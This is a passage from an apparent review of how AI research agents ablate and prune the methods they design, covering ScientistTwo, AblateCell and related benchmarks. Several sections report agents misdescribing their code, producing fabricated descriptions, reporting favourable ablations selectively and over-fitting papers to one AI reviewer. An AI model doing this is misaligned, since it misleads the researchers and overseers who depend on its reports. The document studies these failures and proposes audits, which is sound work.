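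Wen and colleagues ran into a similar difficulty in a production trial of EM Posterior, the method that combines the teacher's labels with the strong model's own judgments. They applied it to Claude Sonnet 4 and a different set of chat comparisons, and the best configuration gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The model's preferences between replies were too weak to correct the labels. The team had asked it only to choose A or B in a single token, and suspects that letting it reason first might have produced better judgments. The trial is therefore weak evidence against the idea itself, but it shows that the published method needs strong enough preferences from the model, which a new model and dataset may not provide.

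Agents that optimize a single benchmark can produce methods that barely transfer to other benchmarks. Chen and colleagues gave one team only the Open-Prompt-Injection benchmark, and its best method closed 70.9% of the headroom there. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, the method closed −11.9% and 2.0% of the headroom, where the negative figure means that training made the model worse. They found the same pattern in the jailbreak experiment with three teams that each optimized one benchmark. On its team's own benchmark, the median agent's best method closed 69.3% of the headroom for the HarmBench team, 24.2% for the JailbreakBench team and 79.2% for the StrongREJECT team. On benchmarks that a team had not optimized, its winning method's average score stayed within 0.03 of the untrained model's.

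The methods from the main searches, which used three to five benchmarks each, did much better. For each of the ten alignment failures, Chen and colleagues applied the selected method to a model 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and it still improved results on the held-out benchmark. The larger models also generally did better in the Petri audits, which played no part in choosing the methods.

These results are consistent with the failed production trial, because the tests on larger models kept the same alignment failure and held-out benchmark, while the production trial changed the model, the dataset and the training infrastructure together. A model 4.7 times larger may also be much more similar to the original model than a production model is.

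### Ablation at the new scale

When a whole method transfers, some of its components may still have stopped helping, as could be true of nanochat's 20 changes at depth 24. Suppose a method has two components, A and B, and the table gives the improvement over each untrained model in points (the numbers are invented):

| Version | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 30 | 24 |
| Without A | 12 | 4 |
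| Without B | 22 | 27 |

The full method clearly works on both models. Component A adds 18 points on the small model and 20 on the large one. Component B adds 8 points on the small model but lowers performance by 3 on the large one, so someone training the large model should remove it. Without the ablations, a user might think the full method's gain is smaller on the large model because that model has less room to improve.

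The change in a component's effect with scale is itself an interaction:

scale interaction of A = [v_large(all) − v_large(all except A)] − [v_small(all) − v_small(all except A)]

This estimate includes noise from four averages instead of two. If results vary equally across seeds at both scales, detecting a change in the component's effect takes twice as many runs per version as detecting an effect of the same size at one scale. Detecting a change of one standard deviation would take about 32 runs of each of the four versions. Testing only whether the component helps on the larger model takes fewer runs: 16 of each of two versions, or 32 in total. If training time grows in proportion to model size, those 32 runs would still take about 75 GPU-hours on a model 4.7 times larger, compared with 16 on the original.

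Chen and colleagues do not report ablations of this kind for their larger models. With a limited budget, the first components to test would be those that use the model's own outputs, since those outputs change with the model. The winning deception method trains on the model's own answers, which should be more accurate in a larger model, but its 50 simple facts may be too easy for a larger model to learn anything from. Learning rates and the strength of capability-retain anchors will probably also need new values, so each reduced version needs some retuning before the experimenter rejects it.

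When a component depends on a particular signal, checking that signal before training can save most of the compute. In the production trial, an experimenter could label a few hundred comparisons and measure how often the model's A-or-B preference is right and whether stronger preferences are more reliable. If the signal is poor, the next step is to replace it, perhaps with judgments made after reasoning. An ablation could then compare the full method with a version that treats both replies as equally likely to be better before it uses the teacher's label. If the two versions perform equally well, the model's preferences contribute nothing in the new setting.

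### Pruning a method

Researchers can use ablation results to prune a method into a simpler one. An early example is Lion, an optimizer for training neural networks that Xiangning Chen and colleagues at Google published in 2023. Their search started from the AdamW optimizer and mutated short programs. The winning program contained many redundant statements, and they deleted those that had no effect on the output. They also removed two functions applied to the gradient, a clipping step and an arcsine, after finding that this didn't hurt performance.

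Another simplification required only algebra. The program kept a running average *v* of the gradients *g* and updated it in two steps, with constants close to these:

m = 0.1g + 0.9v

new v = 1.1m − 0.1g = 0.01g + 0.99v

The two steps are equivalent to one ordinary running average. Simplifications that leave every output unchanged need no new training runs, so it makes sense to do them first. Removing the arcsine changes the outputs, so the experimenter has to test it.

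Li and colleagues call Lion's pruning a one-off manual simplification and present their own comparison of training and test games as more systematic. But they still decided by hand which components to keep, and they looked at the test games while deciding, so those games are not a fully independent test of WOP-CFR or PM-PSRO. They then tested the PSRO algorithms on randomly generated games with three to five players, with 1,000 games per configuration. Both SHOR-PSRO and PM-PSRO beat every established solver. PM-PSRO started more slowly but matched or overtook SHOR-PSRO in several of the larger configurations. This is good evidence that PM-PSRO, the simpler solver, works beyond the games that guided its design.

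An experimenter can build this kind of final test into the pruning procedure:

1. Divide the held-out tasks into two groups. Use one to choose what to remove, and keep the other for the end.
2. Run the full method on new seeds. Write down the largest acceptable loss on the search tasks and on the held-out tasks.
3. Remove each component in turn, and pick the one whose removal does the least harm on the first held-out group.
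4. Run the method without that component on fresh seeds. Accept the removal only if the losses are within the limits, allowing for uncertainty.
5. Repeat from step 3 with the smaller method. When no single removal is acceptable, try removing suspicious components together.
6. Test the final version as a new method on the second held-out group.

Fresh seeds matter in step 4 because the component that looked least useful in step 3 may have looked that way by chance. Each comparison should be with the original full method. If each step is allowed to lose half a point relative to the previous version, ten removals could lose five points without any failing the test.

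The limits also determine where pruning stops. Suppose a user of VAD-CFR accepts up to 10% more exploitability on new games and doesn't care about the four training games. Removing volatility tracking raises exploitability on new games by 7%, so the user can remove it and then measure the boost's effect again in the smaller algorithm. A user who accepts no increase couldn't remove any single component, and could reach WOP-CFR only by removing several at once. A user who mainly wants to solve the training games should keep the complicated version.

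A shorter method will not necessarily generalize better. In *Evolutionary Search for Automated Design of Uncertainty Quantification Methods* (2026), language models were told to design methods that estimate how uncertain another model's claims are, using at most three features. gpt-oss-120B followed the limit consistently, but Claude's methods generalized better. The two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of complexity. Still, it is a reason to judge a pruned method by its held-out performance rather than its length.

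The final test of a pruned method should include retuning it, comparing it with a tuned baseline, and repeating every capability and exploit check that the original method had to pass. Pruning can introduce changes that no ablation covered. SHOR-PSRO resets a strategy's accumulated regret to zero whenever it becomes negative, but the code for PM-PSRO, its pruned version, lets the total stay below zero. This change may explain part of PM-PSRO's better test score, so the improvement can't be credited entirely to Li and colleagues' removal of components.

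## Ablations planned and run by the agents themselves

An agent that can build and test a method can also ablate it. Wen and colleagues say that their weak-to-strong agents usually ran extensive ablations during the search, and so had already removed most components that contributed nothing. If agents can do this reliably, people who use their methods could skip most of the pruning.

Wen and colleagues give little evidence for the claim. They don't report how many ablations the agents ran or any of the results. Complexity leveled off while PGR kept rising, as one would expect if the agents were removing useless parts, but replacing parts one for one would produce the same pattern.

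Overlap Density, an agent-designed method with a PGR of 0.75, ranks training examples by a weighted sum of four signals and trains on the top half. One signal favours examples that the weak teacher labels with moderate confidence, around 89%. The simpler method that scored 0.68 starts with the examples the teacher is most confident about. Each rule might work within its own method, but they favour different examples, so it would be useful to know how Overlap Density performs without its confidence signal.

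Agents that run ablations during a search are also likely to keep too many components. Selection bias makes useless components look useful unless the agent reruns the full method before ablating it. The agents had no set workflow, so each decided for itself whether to do that rerun.

Someone could use the logs to count the ablations for each leading method and check which score the agent compared them with. Wen and colleagues store the logs outside the sandboxes, so that agents can't delete them by accident, and say that the logs record every negative result.

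### ScientistTwo's planner, coder and critic

Some research-agent systems make ablation a fixed stage. ScientistTwo, from Google Cloud, takes a research problem and the best published method for it, searches for a better method, and writes a paper. Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *ScientistTwo*, report that it improved on the published method for 86 of 107 problems from machine-learning conferences, with a median gain of 7.7%. Its ablation stage begins once the system has chosen its best idea:

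1. A planner writes a set of ablations for the method.
2. A coding agent changes the code for each one and runs it.
3. A critic reads the results and either approves the method or asks for a revision.
4. If the critic asks for a revision, an engineering agent changes the method and tests it again.
5. Another agent compares the old and new results. The revision replaces the old method only if it performs better, and the system then plans new ablations for it.

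The cycle ends when the critic approves or the system reaches a limit on the number of rounds.

Nam and colleagues intend this stage to remove redundant components as well as harmful ones. The rule in step 5 removes harmful components because doing so raises the score. But it will usually leave redundant components in, as will any loop that keeps only higher scores. A rule that accepted small drops in score in exchange for fewer components would prune more.

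Another problem is that the critic is instructed to judge whether the component breakdown is "clean". If the system compares the ablated versions with the score that got the method selected, a method that scored well by luck can pass even if none of its components are useful.

The system does better when auditors check its papers against its code. They reran the code for 49 papers and reproduced the reported scores every time. This is good evidence that the agents don't invent numbers, although rerunning the same scripts can also reproduce a lucky result. But in 11 of the 49 papers, the method section didn't match the code until a coding agent listed the discrepancies and a writing agent corrected the text. Without that correction, a row of an ablation table could name a component that the code doesn't contain.

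Nine human reviewers rated 33 of the papers on six aspects and gave ablations the highest average score, 4.3 out of 5. They also slightly preferred these ablations to those in accepted human-written papers. The ratings suggest that ScientistTwo chooses sensible experiments and presents them well, but readers can't tell from a finished table whether the full method's score was due to luck.

### AblateCell's search under a budget

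AblateCell ablates methods that other people wrote. Xia, Yao and colleagues (*AblateCell*, 2026) tested it on three published models, CPA, GEARS and BioLORD, which predict how a cell's gene activity changes when scientists alter its genes or treat it with drugs. The system first gets the original code to run and reproduces its results. It then makes a separate copy of the code for each ablation, so that one change can't affect another.

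For a model with components *C* and a performance score *f*, the effect of component *i* is

Δᵢ = f(C) − f(C without i)

AblateCell measures a component's importance by |Δᵢ|, the absolute value of its leave-one-out effect, and calls the component critical if |Δᵢ| is at least 5% of |f(C)|.

The system has a budget too small to test every component, so it has to choose. It groups possible ablations into families and tries each family at least once. After that, it picks the family with the highest value of

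average reward + β × √(ln(T + 1) / n)

where *T* is the number of ablations run so far and *n* is the number from that family. The second term favours families with few tests. Its weight β is high early on, to encourage exploration, and low near the end. The reward for an ablation is its absolute effect minus a charge for GPU time.

Xia and colleagues compared the five components that AblateCell ranked highest in each model with the five that experts considered most important:

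| Method of choosing ablations | Share of the experts' top five found |
|---|---|
| Random selection | 13.3% |
| Simple rules | 40.0% |
| AblateCell, choosing families at random | 53.3% |
| AblateCell without its knowledge base | 70.0% |
| Full AblateCell | 93.3% |

The full system's result equals finding 14 of 15 components. It shows that the system agrees closely with experts, but not whether it would agree with a complete set of measurements. AblateCell's knowledge base also draws on papers about this kind of model, some of which may report which parts matter. An agent's new method would have no such literature, so 70.0% may be a better guide to AblateCell's performance on one.

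The 5% threshold also needs care because the result can depend on the metric. Removing GEARS's network for processing gene alterations raised the mean squared error by 89.7%, but lowered the correlation between predicted and measured gene activity by only 0.012. The network is clearly critical when judged by error, but it would be critical by correlation only if GEARS's original correlation were 0.24 or less, because 0.012 is 5% of 0.24.

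A fixed percentage threshold also ignores random variation between runs. The CORE scores of seven identical nanochat runs had a range equal to 6.4% of their average, so with one run per version, a component that does nothing could cross the threshold by chance.

AblateCell is designed to find components with large effects, so it is less suited to showing that a component is useless. It moves its budget away from small effects, which need the most runs to measure. It also ignores whether an effect is good or bad, so it gives the same importance to a component that makes a model 10% worse as to one that makes it 10% better. Someone pruning a method should keep the sign of each effect and use more of the budget on components that seem to have little effect.

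### Proposing the right ablations

AblateCell had experts' rankings to match. Abramovich and Chechik tested the planning of ablations more broadly, with two tasks and no code to run.

In the author task, a model reads one of 83 papers through the end of the method section and proposes five ablations. The benchmark compares these with the ablations in the rest of the paper. In the reviewer task, the model reads a complete submission and proposes two missing ablations. This task uses 350 submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, from 2023 to 2025, and their official reviews. A proposal counts as correct if a reviewer asked for the same ablation.

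The table gives recall, the share of the expected ablations that each model proposed when it answered a single prompt:

| Model | Author task | Reviewer task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 52% | 37% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 49% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 48% | 29% |
| o3-mini | 42% | 24% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 41% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39% | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 33% | 32% |

Letting the models work as agents, with tools for searching the files, didn't help. GPT-5.4 did about as well as before, while GPT-OSS-120B's recall on the author task fell from 49% to 14%.

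Ten doctoral students also tried the author task on one paper each. Their F1 score, which combines recall with the share of proposals that were correct, was about 0.65, compared with about 0.42 for GPT-5.4. The students could choose from 15 papers and may have picked familiar topics, so the gap might be smaller on papers assigned at random.

Few proposals that don't match the paper seem to be good ones. Abramovich and Chechik checked 105 of GPT-5.4's proposals on papers set aside for development. Of these, 58 matched an ablation in the paper, seven others were valuable additions, and 40 were neither.

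AbGen, a benchmark that Yilun Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2025, sets an easier version of the planning problem. According to Abramovich and Chechik, the model receives a prepared summary of a natural-language-processing paper and the name of the component to ablate. It only has to design the experiment, and human experts judge the design's quality. AbGen therefore does not test whether the model can identify which components need ablation.

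An agent ablating its own method has an advantage over the models in both benchmarks, because it can list the components by comparing its code with the baseline's. It still has to choose good replacements, which is harder for models than simply removing components, and think of controls that don't correspond to any component, such as giving the baseline the same amount of tuning. If the agent chooses only a few ablations, these results suggest that it will often miss some that a human author would have run.

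### Two missing configurations in 150 logs

Agents could also check ablations that have already been run. One task in the *Act As a Real Researcher* benchmark, by Wang and colleagues, gives an agent 150 experiment logs and an excerpt from a paper about to be submitted. The paper describes a model with three components, A, B and C, and reports average accuracy over 25 seeds for each configuration. The agent has to find which of the eight possible configurations are missing and judge whether the gaps amount to cherry-picking.

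| Components present | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.601 |
| C | 0.679 |
| B | missing |
| B and C | missing |
| A | 0.780 |
| A and C | 0.856 |
| A and B | 0.902 |
| A, B and C | 0.981 |

The paper concludes that A is the most important component and that removing it lowers accuracy in every configuration. But the two configurations missing from the table are the ones with B but not A, so the table doesn't show the effect of removing A while keeping B. The missing results include the leave-one-out test of A on the full model.

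The conclusion could easily be wrong. A adds 0.179 to the baseline, and B adds 0.122 once A is present. If B alone also scored 0.780, B would add 0.179 to the baseline and A would add 0.122 after it, so the two components would be equally important. If B alone scored higher, B would be more important.

The 150 logs exactly match six configurations with 25 seeds each, so an auditor can find the problem only by comparing them with the 200 runs of a complete design. Even then, the auditor can't tell from the logs whether the authors never ran the missing configurations or ran them and deleted the results.

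Wang and colleagues place this task in a category that tests awareness of the research context. The best combination of model and software passed 64.7% of the category's tasks, so current agents can do much of this kind of checking but may miss important problems. In another of the benchmark's tasks, the agent reviews a paper whose experimental results all end in the same digits, a likely sign of fabrication. Of the combinations tested, only Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code noticed the pattern. The same model missed it when run in different software.

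### How agent-run ablations fail

*Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues, 2025) describes a research-agent system that starts from a published paper and its code. The system has up to 50 attempts to beat the published method, and the first working version that does so moves on to ablation. This procedure can select a method that won by luck. If none of the attempts made any real difference and every version, including the published method, had one noisy score, the chance that at least one of 50 attempts would beat the published method's score is 50/51, or 98%. The ablations would then measure each component's contribution to an improvement that doesn't exist.

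In the ablation stage, a language model suggests experiments and a coding agent writes the scripts. The coding agent can't run the scripts itself; a separate program does, which makes it harder for the agent to invent a result file. In the earlier stages, the system treats code as free of bugs once it produces a result file. That standard would be too weak for ablations, because a script can finish normally after removing the wrong component or breaking something that the rest of the method needs. The score then falls, which makes the component being tested look essential even if it isn't.

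An agent may remove more than the intended component, because changing research code correctly is hard. Xia and colleagues cite a benchmark on which even the best language models correctly implemented fewer than 40% of the changes from research papers. AblateCell completed 92% of its ablation tasks without human help, but this doesn't prove that the code removed only the intended component.

The final paper can also describe work inaccurately. Miyai and colleagues list fabricated descriptions, and the difficulty of detecting them, among the risks they observed while developing the system. An ablation section could report an experiment that nobody ran. A reader could not detect this without the logs, since a sentence such as "removing the filter had little effect" is plausible for almost any method.

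Audits can't always resolve such doubts. For most of the claims it checked, the XCIENTIST team couldn't determine whether other research-agent systems had run the methods they described, because the records were incomplete. Even XCIENTIST, which keeps better records, did not test some components of its own memory system.

Agents can misjudge their changes even when the records are accurate. For example, the search that redesigned SmartWay kept a harmful voting step after the complete design did well on the search episodes. An ablation on those same episodes might have made the step look useful.

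### The case for independent ablation

The agent that proposes a method usually benefits from a favourable ablation. In ScientistTwo, for example, a clean breakdown lets the method proceed to the writing stage. Even without intending to deceive anyone, the agent can produce a final table that makes the method look better than it is, by stopping when the results look good and investigating further when they don't.

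Choosing which ablations to report has a similar effect. Suppose an agent removes each of eight useless components once, and scores vary with a standard deviation of 3 points. Even if the full method's score is exactly right, the three largest drops will average about 2.7 points. A paper that reports only those three would make a useless method look well supported.

An AI reviewer may not correct these errors if it has the same weaknesses as the agent. A model that overlooks an exploit while designing a method could overlook it again while planning or reviewing the ablation. The widespread failure to notice the repeated digits suggests that even different models share some blind spots.

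Agents can also learn to satisfy a particular reviewer. ScientistTwo revises its papers and runs extra experiments in response to ScholarPeer, an AI reviewer. Nam and colleagues also had a different AI reviewer, which played no part in the revisions, grade 49 of the papers:

| Stage | Accepted by ScholarPeer | Accepted by the other reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | 46.9% | 49.0% |
| After one round of revisions | 79.6% | 73.5% |
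| After two rounds | 93.9% | 69.4% |

The papers did better with both reviewers after the first round, so that round probably improved them. After the second round they did better only with ScholarPeer, and there is no other sign that it improved them. The decline with the other reviewer was two papers and could be chance.

There are still good arguments for letting agents do the work. Human authors also want their methods to look good, and they leave out useful ablations. In the development set for the reviewer task, authors agreed that reviewers' requests for more ablations were valid in 41 of 50 cases. Human work is also slow. Six experts with two hours per task completed 59% of the combined reproduction and ablation work on the three cell models, compared with 89% for AblateCell, although the experts worked without outside references.

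Agents make it practical to test every component instead of a chosen few. AblateCell's model calls cost about $6 on average, and it can keep writing small variations of the same program. But its compute still costs money. At 30 minutes per run, the 189 runs needed to test eight components for effects of one standard deviation would take about 95 GPU-hours, more than the 75 needed to train all 150 methods in one search of the August study.

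Agents also leave more complete records than most human researchers, because the software around them can save every action. Others can therefore check an agent's ablation without trusting the agent. The strongest argument for independence is thus an argument against relying on the agent's own summary, not against having agents write and run the experiments.

The independent experimenter could also be another agent that ablates the method from its code, as AblateCell does with published models, provided it gains nothing from the result. Using a different underlying model would help, as would withholding the original agent's explanation until the new agent has made its own list of components.

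### Requirements for a credible result

The ablation plan should be finalized after the search ends and before any ablation runs. It should list every component in the code, its replacement, the tests, the number of seeds and the smallest effect that matters. The August study froze each agent's mini-paper before scoring, and the same system could store an ablation plan. The agent can draft the plan, but a person or an independent agent should add anything missing, since models often omit ablations that human researchers consider important.

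Ablations that the agent ran during the search can inform the plan, but they shouldn't count as final results, because the agent may have chosen components and settings in response to them. If a planned ablation can't be run, the report should give the reason instead of leaving the row out.

The software that launches the experiments should keep the logs in storage that the agent can't change. Each entry should record the code version, settings, seed, start time and result, including for runs that crash or stop early. An auditor can then compare the logs with the plan. In the example with 150 logs, an auditor with a plan for eight configurations and 25 seeds each would have seen that 50 runs were missing.

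Someone other than the original agent should then rerun the ablation on new seeds and a held-out benchmark. They also need to inspect the code changes, because rerunning a faulty ablation will repeat the error. If the budget is too small to repeat everything, they can rerun the full method, the ablations behind the main claims and a random selection of the rest. They should make that selection after the agent has submitted its results, so the agent can't take extra care with the ablations that will be checked.

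Rerunning a random subset of ablations can miss isolated errors. If two of eight ablations are wrong, rerunning three at random has a 64% chance of including at least one of the two, and rerunning four has a 79% chance. If a rerun differs from the original by more than seed noise can explain, the experimenter should therefore repeat the remaining ablations.
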